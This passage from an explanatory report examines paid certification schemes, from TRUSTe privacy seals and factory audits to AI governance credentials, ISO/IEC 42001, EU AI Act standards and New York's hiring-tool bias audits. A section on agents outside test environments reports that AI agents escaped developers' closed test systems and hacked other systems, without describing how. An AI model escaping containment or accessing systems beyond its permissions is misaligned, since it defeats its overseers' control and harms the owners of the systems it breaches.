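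Of 924 websites with TRUSTe's seal, 50 (5.4%) were untrustworthy by these tests, compared with 2.5% of websites without it. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity, and when he compared only sites with sign-up forms or downloads, which have more ways to fail the tests.

BBBOnLine, a stricter competing privacy seal, required applicants to belong to a local Better Business Bureau and go through a detailed evaluation. Only 3 of its 287 certified sites, about 1%, were untrustworthy. Edelman sees this as a sign that stricter checks helped. The evidence is weak, because three sites are very few and his estimate for sites with forms or downloads, though also imprecise, points the other way. BBBOnLine had a backlog of applicants, attracted few members and later closed to new ones.

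TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of the study, saying that 12% of applicants failed to earn the seal and that every successful applicant had to make changes first. It also said that SiteAdvisor was not an authority on privacy. This last objection is partly right, because TRUSTe's rules did not limit how many emails a site could send, so a site could follow them all and still fail SiteAdvisor's tests. But visitors probably took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general.

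TRUSTe's members also seem to have become less trustworthy over time. SiteAdvisor rated 1.8% of the January 2000 members untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the January 2006 members. Edelman had to apply recent ratings to old membership lists, so he could not see how the sites behaved at the time. He suggests that reputable early members gave the seal a good name, and that worse sites could profit from it until users caught on.

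TRUSTe promised to recheck every certified company annually. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, alleged that it had failed to do so more than 1,000 times between 2006 and January 2013. The FTC also alleged that TRUSTe had let clients keep calling it a non-profit after it became a for-profit company in 2008. TRUSTe settled in November 2014, agreeing to pay $200,000 without admitting wrongdoing. The final order of March 2015 barred it from misrepresenting its certification process (FTC 2015).

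TRUSTe said it missed less than 10% of the checks due and that these involved companies with multiyear contracts, according to PNRC's *FTC Penalizes TRUSTe* (2014). Most of these companies had two-year contracts, and TRUSTe reviewed them every other year.

MediaPost's *TRUSTe Finalizes Settlement With FTC* reported that consumer groups called the settlement payment "far too low to deter future violations". The FTC replied that it was a significant portion of what clients had paid for the missing reviews. That is a weak defence, because the payment comes to less than $200 for each missing review. A penalty that takes back only part of the fee leaves the certifier better off even if it is certain to be caught, so any real deterrent would have to come from the bad publicity.

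### Can reputation keep certifiers honest?

Defenders of the client-pays model argue that certifiers can report honestly under it because their business depends on trust. A few scandals could destroy that business, and this risk should matter more to a certifier than any one client's fees. Even the evidence from Gujarat gives this view some support.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *What Does Reputation Buy?*, measured the accuracy of 17 audit firms that plants had chosen and paid under the old rules. Most understated pollution, but a few were roughly accurate. Plants seem to have paid accurate auditors more. An auditor at the 75th percentile of accuracy earned about 12% more per audit than one at the 25th, though with so few firms this could be chance.

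Plants with accurate auditors also received fewer costly penalties. Duflo and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that cleaner plants hired these auditors to show the regulator that they had little to hide. This could work because the regulator, according to its head, knew which auditors were good and which were bad. But the accurate auditors served only a small part of the market, and most reports remained unreliable.

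Reputation can discipline certifiers more widely only if their failures become visible, people trace those failures to the certifier, and buyers care. Some failures are obvious. In 2012, weeks after auditors certified working conditions at a factory in Pakistan, a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them behind locked exits (Short and colleagues give this example). Others, such as a false pollution reading or a skipped privacy check, may never come to light. The FTC's case against TRUSTe covered missed checks going back eight years.

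Even a visible failure may not damage the certifier's reputation. If someone steals patients' scans from the hospital's X-ray supplier, the patients will blame the hospital or the supplier. Few will ask which accountant signed the SOC 2 report, and fewer could tell whether a proper examination would have found the weakness. The hospital's purchasing department could find out, but if its rules require only that suppliers have a report, it has little reason to refuse one from a lenient firm.

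A certifier may not want the best possible reputation for accuracy. *Two-Sided Reputation in Certification Markets* shows in a theoretical model that greater accuracy attracts good sellers but can drive away weak ones, who also pay fees. A certifier already known to be accurate may therefore earn more by becoming less accurate. Competition from a second certifier helps if each seller gets only one certificate, but it can make the problem worse if sellers collect several.

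Outside scrutiny can make reputation a more effective check. Carolyn Hodge of TRUSTe wrote in a reply on its blog that some companies were no longer in its programme because Edelman had pointed them out. Another analysis of supply-chain audits, by Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), found that working conditions improved more where suppliers were at greater risk of exposure and their customers were more sensitive to it.

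## Which AI governance certificates are on sale, and what does each one test?

People and companies seeking an AI governance certificate pay the body that assesses them. AI governance means the policies, duties and checks with which an organisation controls the AI it builds or uses. As of late 2026, certificates for individuals mostly test knowledge of the field's vocabulary, laws and risks. The main certificate for organisations, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how a company manages its AI. A few smaller schemes assess an AI product itself.

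### The IAPP's exam

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP) sells the Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) certificate. The first candidates sat the exam in April 2024, according to Training Camp's *What Is AIGP*, and nobody needs a degree, work experience or an earlier certificate to enter.

The AIGP exam has 100 multiple-choice questions, of which IAPP scores 85, and takes about three hours, including a short break. Candidates take it at a test centre or at home with online supervision. They need 300 points to pass on a scale from 100 to 500, but this doesn't show what share of the questions they must get right. The fee is $799, or $649 for IAPP members, according to *IAPP AIGP Exam*.

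To keep the certificate, holders must also pay a fee and earn continuing education credits. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) lists a maintenance fee of $250 for two years. Members don't pay it, but membership costs $295 a year. Over the first two years, the exam and upkeep therefore cost a non-member $1,049 and a member $1,239.

The syllabus has four parts: the foundations of AI governance, the laws and standards that apply to AI, governing AI development, and governing AI deployment and use. The IAPP recommends at least 30 hours of study. In the 1990s, people who had recently earned Microsoft's network certificate reported studying for an average of 216 hours, though a reported average is not directly comparable with a recommended minimum.

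The verbs in an IAPP syllabus give some idea of what the exam questions demand. *Body of Knowledge CIPM*, the syllabus for one of IAPP's privacy certificates, uses verbs such as "identify" and "evaluate" to indicate how complex the questions are. These verbs correspond to levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks mental tasks from remembering a fact to creating something new. In the AIGP syllabus, five of the 13 main headings begin with "understand", including all four on law. The other eight begin with more active verbs, such as "govern", "evaluate" and "perform", but the exam tests all of these skills with multiple-choice questions.

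The study guide's sample questions are fairly easy. One asks what makes an AI system explainable, and offers "understandable to human beings" as one of four answers. Another asks about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment. A careful reader could probably answer both without training. The third, which is harder, asks which three of five measures a company should track once a model is in use, and gives no credit for getting only two. Someone guessing has a one in ten chance of getting it right, compared with one in four on an ordinary question.

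About 30% of the exam is based on scenarios, according to Training Camp. These questions can test judgement to some extent, because candidates have to work out which rule matters in each case. But the exam has no practical task. One might give candidates the technical file for an AI system that reads X-rays and ask them to write the impact assessment, with marks for noticing that the developer had tested the system only on adults.

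IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* claims more than the exam can establish. It says a certified person "will know how to implement responsible AI practices" at every stage of development, but a person can pass without ever having worked on an AI system.

The IAPP also has to keep the exam up to date. It typically replaces 10–15% of the questions in each version every year, according to its *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*. At that rate, more than half of the questions would still be in use after three years. That may be fast enough for basic concepts, but probably not for questions about what AI systems can do. The IAPP has also revised the syllabus, for example to include AI laws other than the European Union's AI Act.

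The number of people who hold the AIGP is unclear. Tech Jacks Solutions' *IAPP AIGP Certification* puts it at about 4,000 worldwide, while Glacis says more than 4,000 people signed up in the first month. The first figure may be a misreported version of the second, in which case it is more than two years old and counts people who had not yet passed. The IAPP doesn't seem to publish a total.

ANAB, an American accreditor, has accredited four of the IAPP's older certificates, all in privacy, under the international standard for certifying people. The IAPP does not list the AIGP among them, though that doesn't mean the AIGP is a worse exam.

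### How privacy law prepared the market

The AIGP follows a pattern from the IAPP's work in privacy. Since May 2018, the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has required public authorities, and companies that monitor people or handle sensitive data on a large scale, to appoint a data protection officer with expert knowledge of the law. But it doesn't specify an exam or degree to prove this knowledge.

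The regulation therefore required thousands of employers to fill a specialised job by the same date, and many had no specialist to judge the applicants. The IAPP, a private association, already offered a certificate in European privacy law, which gave employers a convenient way to recognise people who might be able to do the job. Its membership grew quickly in the years around the deadline.

Many privacy professionals now work on AI. When the IAPP released the first AIGP syllabus, Brenda Leong, who was editing the course, said companies were clearly asking privacy professionals to lead their AI projects, according to the IAPP. The IAPP could therefore sell the new certificate to its existing members, who already knew the part of the syllabus on how privacy law applies to AI.

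The AI Act places many duties on companies, but it has no equivalent of the GDPR's requirement that some of them appoint a data protection officer. Demand for the AIGP therefore depends more on employers' choices, and could fall faster if they decide existing lawyers or engineers can do the work.

### ISACA's certificates for auditors and risk managers

ISACA, an association of IT auditors and security specialists, passed 200,000 members in November 2026, according to India Education Diary's *ISACA Reaches 200,000 Members Advancing Digital Trust and AI Governance* (2026). ISACA has launched three AI certificates since 2025, all for people who already hold another professional qualification.

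| Certificate | Launch | Who can earn it | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced in AI Audit (AAIA) | May 2025 | Holders of ISACA's IT audit certificate, or of certain accounting and internal audit qualifications if they work in IT audit or advice | AI governance and risk; AI operations; auditing tools and techniques |
| Advanced in AI Security Management (AAISM) | August 2025 | Holders of either of two security certificates, CISM and CISSP | Governance and programme management; risk management; technologies and controls |
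| Advanced in AI Risk (AAIR) | April 2026 | People with experience in IT risk who hold one of 25 listed qualifications | Risk governance; risk over a system's life; risk programme management |

The audit certificate is closest to AI assurance. Its exam has 90 multiple-choice questions and lasts two and a half hours. The exam costs $459 for ISACA members and $599 for others, and those who pass pay ISACA another $50 to apply for the certificate.

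Each question on the AAIA exam has four options and one best answer, and candidates don't have to audit anything. According to ISACA's *What is covered on the AAIA exam?*, 46% of the exam deals with AI operations, including data, testing and incidents. Only 21%, or about 19 questions, deals with auditing tools and techniques, such as choosing a sample and collecting evidence.

ISACA also sells preparation for its own exams, including a review manual, an online course, a workshop and a database of more than 200 practice questions, according to its *AI auditing needs leaders. Become one*. Most candidates can take the exam at home, but those in India, mainland China and Hong Kong must go to a test centre, presumably to make cheating harder.

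The entry conditions may be worth more to an employer than the exam. In the earlier example, 30 of 100 candidates were competent, as were 56% of those who passed a reasonably good exam. Suppose that requiring an audit qualification raises the number of competent candidates to 60 in 100. About 82% of those who pass the same exam will then be competent. Most of that figure comes from the older qualification. But a good financial auditor may know little about AI, so the new exam has to test what the older qualification doesn't cover.

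ISACA plans to launch a fourth certificate, Advanced in AI Governance, in early 2027, and was accepting applications for a trial version in October 2026, according to *AI Training Critical as Governance Challenges Grow* (Maundrill, 2026). It will compete directly with the AIGP. Chris Dimitriadis, ISACA's chief global strategy officer, described it as an umbrella for people working in security, audit and risk. He also said uptake of ISACA's AI training had been positive, but ISACA has apparently not published how many people have earned each certificate.

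ISC2, the association behind the CISSP security certificate, expects to launch its first AI security certificate in early 2027. Poireault (2026) reported in *First ISC2 AI Security Certification Expected for Early 2027* that ISC2 was looking for 3,000 volunteers to take a pilot exam. ISC2 can use a large pilot to find questions that are confusing or too easy before anyone's career depends on them, but not to find out whether the people who pass do better work.

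### What holders earn

The IAPP's *Salary and Jobs Report 2025-26* (2025) surveyed more than 1,600 people from over 60 countries in March and April 2025. People with one IAPP certificate generally had a higher median salary than people with none, and those with several earned more still. The IAPP's summary gives no percentage. Tech Jacks Solutions, citing the 2023 edition, reports premiums of 13% for one certificate and more than 27% for several.

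At least 77% of the 2025 respondents had an IAPP certificate, so the comparison group contained at most about 370 people, across dozens of countries and several professions. The survey also has the same selection problem as the salary figures for network engineers. The IAPP warns that the results don't necessarily prove cause and effect, but adds that employees with more qualifications "tend to be more valuable to their organizations".

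These premiums are also weak evidence about the AIGP in particular. The 2023 survey came before its first exam and the 2025 survey only about a year after, so most of the certificates in the data must have been in privacy. The 2025 report gives an average base salary of $190,000 for people in legal and compliance jobs in AI governance, but someone who passes the AIGP may not get such a job.

### What ISO/IEC 42001 requires

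ISO/IEC 42001 covers a company's procedures for managing AI. The hospital's X-ray supplier could lack these even if its compliance officer had taken the AIGP. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published the standard in December 2023. It has the same structure as ISO 9001 and ISO 27001, so a company with either certificate can adapt much of what it already does.

The requirements are in seven clauses, numbered 4 to 10. The examples on the right are for the X-ray supplier.

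| Clause | What the company must do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Context | Decide what the system covers and whose interests matter | Include the fracture detector but leave out the office chatbot |
| 5. Leadership | Adopt an AI policy and assign duties | Make one manager responsible for deciding on each release |
| 6. Planning | Assess risks and effects on people, and set objectives | Consider whether the detector misses more fractures in children |
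| 7. Support | Provide people, skills and documents | Train staff to record errors that hospitals report |
| 8. Operation | Carry out the plans and repeat assessments when necessary | Reassess the detector before replacing its model |
| 9. Performance evaluation | Monitor results, audit itself and review the system | Compare reported errors with the objective every quarter |
| 10. Improvement | Correct failings and prevent them from recurring | Find out why nobody followed up a hospital's complaint |

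An annex lists 38 controls, which are measures a company can use to meet these requirements. They cover policies, responsibilities, resources, impact assessments, the stages of a system's life, data, information for users, responsible use and suppliers. One concerns keeping records of where data came from. The company decides which controls apply to it and explains any omissions in a Statement of Applicability. The annex leaves technical security to ISO 27001, according to AI Era's *ISO/IEC 42001*.

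The certification audit has the same two stages and three-year cycle as an ISO 9001 audit. KPMG's plan for one client adds an apparently optional "pre-audit" before the first stage, which lets the client find and fix gaps early. Since July 2025, a companion standard has set additional requirements for certifiers (ISO, 2025).

Suppose the X-ray supplier has 12 AI systems and the auditor picks three. For each one, the auditor might ask for the impact assessment, the training data records, the test results, the name of the person who approved the release, and any complaints since. The auditor would then interview some of the people named in these records. If two of the 12 systems have no impact assessment, a random sample of three will miss both about 55% of the time. The auditor can improve those odds by choosing the riskiest systems instead of picking at random.

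### Scopes, holders and numbers

A company can seek certification for all of its AI or only part of it, so the scope printed on the certificate is as important as the company's name. A certificate issued in April 2026 to Auditdata (2026), a Danish company, covers the use of AI to support software development, operation and product improvement, in consulting services and in internal processes. It refers to a dated version of the company's Statement of Applicability and includes the statement that the certificate "does not authorize the labeling of products, processes and services".

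The scope of Auditdata's certificate mentions only the use of AI to help write software, not AI inside the company's products, though a quick reader might assume it covers both. A customer that cares about AI in the products should ask to see the Statement of Applicability.

Amazon's ISO 42001 certificate covers four services, according to AWS News Feed's *AWS successfully completed its first surveillance audit for ISO 42001:2023* (2026): Bedrock, which gives customers access to AI models; Q Business, an assistant for company information; Textract, which reads scanned documents; and Transcribe, which turns speech into text. The auditor made its first yearly return visit in November 2025 and reported no findings. Amazon also sells other AI services, so a hospital would have to check whether the certificate covers the one it uses.

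Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received its certificate in January 2025. AI Governance Handbook's *International Standards (ISO/IEC)* calls this the first, but Amazon's is probably older, because the first return visit normally takes place within a year of certification. The handbook also lists the software company UiPath, Singapore's Changi Airport, and IBM, for its Granite models, as holders. The same standard has to fit both companies that develop leading models and companies that mainly use models developed by others.

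Some holders describe the certificate loosely. IQ-EQ (2025) announced that it was among the first in its sector "to achieve this accreditation", though it meant certification. The mistake is probably innocent, but it makes the certificate sound more official than it is.

About 350 organisations worldwide held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate by mid-2026, according to industry estimates cited by NovelVista, a training company. NovelVista cautions that ISO keeps no official worldwide total for this standard. The true number could be much higher, since an unofficial list can easily miss certificates that companies haven't announced. Even ten times as many would be tiny beside the 1.47 million certificates for ISO 9001. A fifth of businesses in the European Union used AI in 2025, according to *AI management standard*, a guide from Estonia's standards body, EVS, so nearly all of them must have lacked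 this certificate.

So few suppliers hold the certificate that it is a poor test for excluding them. A hospital that insisted on it would reject almost every bidder, including good ones that had not applied. The number of holders could rise quickly if large customers required the certificate in their contracts, as they did with ISO 9001.

### Certificates for products and agents

Two smaller schemes come closer to testing the AI itself. The IEEE, an international association of engineers, runs CertifAIEd, which assesses AI products against ethical criteria on transparency, accountability, algorithmic bias and privacy. It also certifies people trained to apply the criteria. The supplier could submit its fracture detector to CertifAIEd, whereas for ISO/IEC 42001 it would submit its management system.

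AIUC-1, created by an American start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, is a newer scheme for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. It involves a review of the applicant's procedures and technical tests of the agent, and the certificate is linked to insurance. An insurer that has to pay for an agent's mistakes has an incentive to want accurate tests, an incentive that a certifier paid only by its client may lack. But the insurer also wants to sell policies, and it will have few past claims to help it learn which test results predict losses.

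### Eighteen initiatives, and six new ones

Many other groups are writing guidance that certificates might one day draw on. Zenity, which sells security products for AI agents, maps 18 AI security initiatives around the world in *Coalition Chaos* (2026). It found that at least six launched between April and August 2026. The initiatives range from government programmes to industry alliances, and some have not yet produced anything an outsider can examine.

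Google and Microsoft take part in ten of the 18 initiatives each, and Anthropic in eight. Seven initiatives are working on agent security, mostly without visible coordination, and Zenity warns that they may produce incompatible standards. On 27 July, Microsoft announced an alliance for outside testing and Nvidia launched one for open security tools. Two separate organisations call themselves the "AI-ISAC"; an ISAC is a centre where companies share information about threats.

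Only two or three of the initiatives deal with certification and compliance, and Zenity concludes that most AI safety governance is still voluntary and self-reported. This may disappoint companies that want outside checks, but it may be too early for more certificates. A certifier that built an exam or audit around one of the seven approaches to agent security might have to start again if the industry settled on another. Zenity would benefit if more companies worried about agent security, but the overlaps it describes are easy to check in the groups' own announcements.

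### The case for buying one now

Certificates can be useful even before anyone has shown that they identify better workers or safer companies, partly because they can give the different professions that govern AI a shared vocabulary. IAPP's *AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) lists data scientists, project managers, lawyers and social scientists among its intended candidates. A lawyer who has learned that "data drift" means a change over time in the data a model receives can ask an engineer whether a model that reads X-rays still works after a hospital buys new scanners. The AIGP probably can't go very deep if it has to suit all these people, but it doesn't need much depth to teach them a shared vocabulary.

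The syllabuses also give newcomers a course of study. One candidate, writing in DataGrail's *The Essential AIGP Certification Study Guide for Privacy Teams*, credits the AIGP with teaching terminology, relevant laws and the frameworks that companies use to limit risk. Someone could learn most of this from free material, but would first have to know what to look for. Many employers offer no alternative. In a 2025 ISACA poll of more than 3,000 professionals in fields such as security and audit, reported by Maundrill, 32% said their organisation gave no AI training to any employee. ISACA sells such training, so it has an interest in the result, but the problem is probably real.

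Certification can also make an organisation decide who is responsible for its AI. In other ISACA research, 56% of such professionals did not know how fast their organisation could shut down its AI after a security incident (ISACA). At the X-ray supplier, preparing for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit would force managers to decide who may switch off the fracture detector and whom the hospital should call at night. A personal certificate does less to settle this, because passing an exam doesn't give anyone the authority to stop a release. Lagonsin (2026), in *ISACA launches AI risk certification amid governance gap*, describes the risk certificate as aimed at experienced people whose employers are already asking them to oversee AI. These people may get the training just after they take on the responsibility, but that is still better than having no training.

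## What does an AI governance certificate show about an AI system?

An AI governance certificate shows very little about how a particular AI system behaves. A personal certificate such as the AIGP shows that its holder passed an exam. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows that an auditor found that a stated part of a company has suitable procedures for managing AI. Such procedures make a careful release more likely, but a buyer still needs test results to know how well a system works.

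### A new model a month after the audit

Suppose the X-ray supplier passes its ISO/IEC 42001 audit in March and replaces the model in its fracture detector in April. The certificate remains valid and unchanged. If its scope covers the detector, the hospital can draw the following conclusions.

| Question about the April model | Evidence from the March certificate |
|---|---|
| Does the supplier have an AI policy and a manager responsible for releases? | Yes, as of March |
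| Does it have a process for assessing risks before a release? | Yes, as of March |
| Did it follow that process this time? | Probably, if it had done so for the releases the auditor checked |
| How many fractures does the model miss? | None |
| Does it miss more fractures in children than the old model did? | None |

The hospital could investigate the last two questions itself. It might run 200 past scans with confirmed fractures through both versions of the detector. If the old version misses 5% of fractures and the new one 10%, the hospital should see about 10 misses from the old version and 20 from the new one. That difference would be reason enough to call the supplier before switching. The hospital would also need scans without fractures to check for false alarms, because a model that reports a fracture in every image would have no misses.

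James Kavanagh, who spent nearly two decades building and working in management systems at Microsoft and Amazon, calls certification "a genuine achievement". But he argues in *You Achieved ISO42001 Certification. Welcome to the Start Line* (2026) that it reveals "almost nothing about whether any specific AI system is actually behaving safely". He recommends using safety cases, a method from the offshore industry. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specific system is acceptably safe in a specific context. For the fracture detector, the argument might be that a radiologist also reads every scan, that the model found 95% of fractures in this hospital's own images, and that staff can switch it off within minutes. Kavanagh sells courses on AI governance, so he gains if certified companies feel they have more to learn. But he does not seem to oppose certificates,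 since his courses include preparation for the AIGP exam.

Yearly audits also fit badly with frequent releases. Suppose the supplier releases a new model every three months, in April, July, October and January. When the auditor returns in March, three of the four will be out of use. The auditor can still read the records for all of them, and may discover that nobody tested the April model on children, but the hospital will have stopped using that model in July, eight months earlier.

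A laboratory test of the model would go out of date even faster. A test report from March would describe a model that the hospital stopped using in April. The supplier's release procedure could stay the same through all four replacements, and if staff follow it, each new model gets its own tests. This is a good reason to certify procedures when products change quickly, but it depends on staff following them in the months when no auditor is due. The research on environmental certificates found that certified facilities differed widely in whether staff did this.

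### Agents outside their test environments

In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped the closed-off computer systems in which developers test them and had hacked other systems. The European Commission questioned both companies about safety incidents, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Reuters (December 2026), summarising a Bloomberg report, said the Commission planned to open formal investigations as soon as that month.

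Anthropic and OpenAI both hold ISO/IEC 42001 certificates. Anthropic has had one since January 2025. The think tank CEPA lists OpenAI as a holder, alongside Google Cloud, Microsoft and others, in an article from the second half of 2026, so OpenAI may have obtained its certificate after some of the incidents.

The test environments in these incidents may have been outside the certificates' scope, so the incidents don't prove that certification failed. CEPA notes that large technology companies have had parts of their AI operations certified. A developer's certificate could cover the products its customers use but not the research laboratory where staff test unreleased agents. In that case, the auditor would have had no reason to inspect the test environment, and customers would have been wrong to read the certificate as a judgement on the whole company.

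If the audit covered the laboratory, the auditor should have asked whether the company had considered that an agent might escape, who was responsible for preventing it, and how anyone would notice. A company could have good answers and still suffer an incident. ISO/IEC 42001 requires companies to correct failings and stop them from recurring, but doesn't require them to prevent every incident. An auditor could therefore reasonably renew the certificate of a developer that detected an escape quickly and fixed the cause.

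To find out whether certification makes such incidents less likely, researchers would have to compare certified and uncertified developers that run similar tests and are equally open about their incidents. Otherwise, as with data breaches, the developers that look hardest for problems would appear the least safe.

The law may have a similar gap. Some lawyers argue that a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the AI Act, according to The Next Web (*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, October 2026).

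### What counts under the European AI Act

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of "high-risk" systems, which include many systems used in hiring or built into regulated products. One of these duties, in Article 17, is to have a quality management system. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate gives a company no special legal standing when it has to show that it meets this duty, whereas following a harmonised standard does.

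A harmonised standard is a European standard that a recognised standards body writes at the European Commission's request. The Commission checks the finished text against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. The European Ombudsman, which investigates complaints about EU institutions, explains that once the reference is published, companies that follow the standard are automatically deemed to comply with the corresponding legal requirements. This legal "presumption of conformity" comes from following the standard, so a company doesn't need to buy a certificate to benefit from it.

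In May 2023, the Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for standards on high-risk AI. They missed the original deadline of April 2025 and a later one of August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. ISO/IEC 42001 came out during this wait. In May 2024, the EU's AI Office indicated that the standard was not fully aligned with the Act, and it is not among the harmonised standards, according to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*.

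CEN and CENELEC instead wrote a new standard, EN 18286, for the Act's quality management duty. It applies to organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) calls it the first standard in support of the Act. According to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital regulation, CEN and CENELEC adopted EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and it took effect as a harmonised standard on 14 October.

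Some sellers advertised the standard's legal benefit before it took effect. On 23 July, nearly three months before the Commission recognised the standard, BSI's *Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches* (2026) described it as "providing presumption of conformity". A company that bought the standard that week would have got the right document, but the presumption did not yet apply. BSI, Britain's national standards body, sells standards and also certifies companies to ISO/IEC 42001.

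EN 18286 still concerns how a provider manages its work. Following the standard would help the X-ray supplier show that it meets the quality management duty, but not that its detector is accurate enough or that a radiologist can overrule the detector. The Act has separate requirements for accuracy and human oversight, and the standards bodies were still working on the other standards in October 2026. Developers of general-purpose models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, have no harmonised standard to follow for those models because the Commission hasn't requested one. It recommends a code of practice, which carries no presumption of conformity.

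Companies now have more time to prepare. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), dated 8 July, amended the AI Act partly because the standards were late. The high-risk duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. The second date probably applies to the fracture detector, because software that reads X-rays is usually a medical device. Consultants who used the original dates to sell their services had a weaker argument than those who repaired computers before 1 January 2000, because legislators could postpone the AI Act's deadlines but not the arrival of 2000.

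Companies that have already paid for ISO/IEC 42001 certification still benefit from it, because it overlaps with the European standard. CEPA expects many companies to adopt both, ISO/IEC 42001 for customers around the world and the European standard for European law. Large companies can afford the duplication, but small suppliers may struggle to pay for the extra consultants and auditors.

Private standards bodies therefore write texts with considerable legal force. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, some EU officials attend the committee's meetings to check that the drafts fit the Act, but they don't help write them. On 27 November 2026, the ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more transparency about how these standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

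### New York's compulsory hiring audits

New York City instead requires companies to measure what their AI systems do. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required employers that rely heavily on AI for hiring or promotion decisions to have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. Employers must post a summary of the results online and tell candidates that they use the software. The city was the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial algorithms, which created the first compulsory market for AI audits.

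The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. Each group gets an impact ratio:

impact ratio = the group's selection rate / the highest selection rate of any group.

If a tool selects 200 of 400 men and 170 of 400 women, the rates are 50% and 42.5%, and the women's impact ratio is 0.425 / 0.5, or 0.85. American regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer could post a ratio of 0.3 and still comply, though it might face legal trouble under other laws.

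Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, examined all 116 audits they could find from about the first 16 months of the law. They concluded that the audits were inadequate as evaluations of bias, partly because many applicants had not given their sex or race. If another 200 applicants in the example above had left the question about sex blank, and the tool had selected 50 of them, the published impact ratio would still be 0.85, which passes the four-fifths rule. But if all 200 were women, the tool would have selected 220 of 600 women, or about 37%, and the true ratio would be 0.73, which fails the rule.

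When a tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the audit counts how many people in each group score above the median. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the impact ratio is a perfect 1. But the employer may interview only the top 20. If 15 of those are men, it interviews 15% of the men and 5% of the women, a ratio of 0.33. Gerchick and colleagues criticised the audits for using measures that don't match how employers use the tools.

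The audits were also hard to find. Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for them on the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect, as reported in *Null Compliance*. Only 18 had posted an audit, and 13 had posted the notice to candidates.

The other 373 employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such software. Others may have decided that the law didn't cover their software, since it covers a tool only if its output is the only factor, outweighs every other factor, or overrules a human's conclusion. Employers largely judge this for themselves, so two companies could use identical software and only one would need an audit. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some employers stopped using the tools. Wright and colleagues introduced the term "null compliance"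 for cases where nobody outside the company can tell whether a missing audit is a violation.

Employers also had reasons to keep a bad result private. The fine is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 for a year-long violation, while a discrimination lawsuit can cost much more. In the published audits that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair, or employers with unfair ones may not have posted their audits.

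The city did little to find out which. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, the state's chief auditor, called the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The responsible city department had reviewed 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's hotline, and 75% of these never reached the department. Enforcement relied on complaints, but rejected applicants often had no way of knowing that software had assessed them, so few cases could have come to light. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

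Gujarat's factory audits worked better under the new rules because someone repeated the measurements and the regulator threatened to close the worst polluters. New York had a number that anyone could calculate, but it had no repeat measurements and no comparable threat from a regulator. Its experience is therefore weak evidence against measuring AI systems, but fairly strong evidence that measurement achieves little if employers decide whether to measure and nobody properly checks the results.

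### Is AI too different for the comparison?

Earlier certificates worked best when people agreed on how to measure quality, the technology was fairly stable, failures were easy to see, and buyers could learn from them. AI systems often don't meet these conditions, though some come much closer than others.

In Gujarat, an engineering college could repeat an auditor's smoke reading because both used the same units and the same legal limit. A fracture detector is nearly as easy to check, since a hospital can compare its results with diagnoses that doctors later confirm. A hiring tool has an impact ratio, but researchers dispute how much that ratio shows about discrimination. An agent that can write software, send emails and buy things has no single error rate, because its performance depends on the task. Evidence about factory certificates may therefore be more relevant to the fracture detector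 than evidence about agents would be.

Earlier technologies also changed quickly. Novell and Microsoft withdrew certificates when their software changed, and cloud suppliers update their services throughout the period a SOC 2 report covers. But a programmer who changes how a supplier closes old accounts can usually predict what else the change will affect. Replacing an AI model can change the answer on any scan, including scans the old model read correctly. Old test results are therefore weaker evidence about an updated AI model than about most other updated products.

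How soon anyone notices an AI system's failure depends on how the system is used. If a fracture detector misses a broken wrist, the patient will probably come back in pain, but an applicant rejected by a biased hiring tool usually learns only that someone else got the job. Visitors to websites with TRUSTe's privacy seal had a similar problem, since they could seldom tell which site had passed on their email address. For hiring tools, the record of privacy seals is therefore probably a better guide than that of ISO 9001.

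Buyers have rarely been well informed about new technology, and with AI the seller may be uninformed too. In Akerlof's model, the owner of a used car knows its quality, but the X-ray supplier may not know how its April model will perform on images from this hospital's older scanners. An auditor can't uncover what nobody knows, so someone has to test the model to find out.

People have drawn opposite conclusions from these differences. Some think the record of earlier certificates has little relevance to AI. The gains that Corbett and colleagues found at ISO 9001 companies came from lower production costs, in factories that could count their waste and faulty goods. A company that can't measure how well its AI agent works may follow every procedure and improve nothing, because its staff don't know which changes helped. People who hold this view think money for certificates would be better spent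 on tests.

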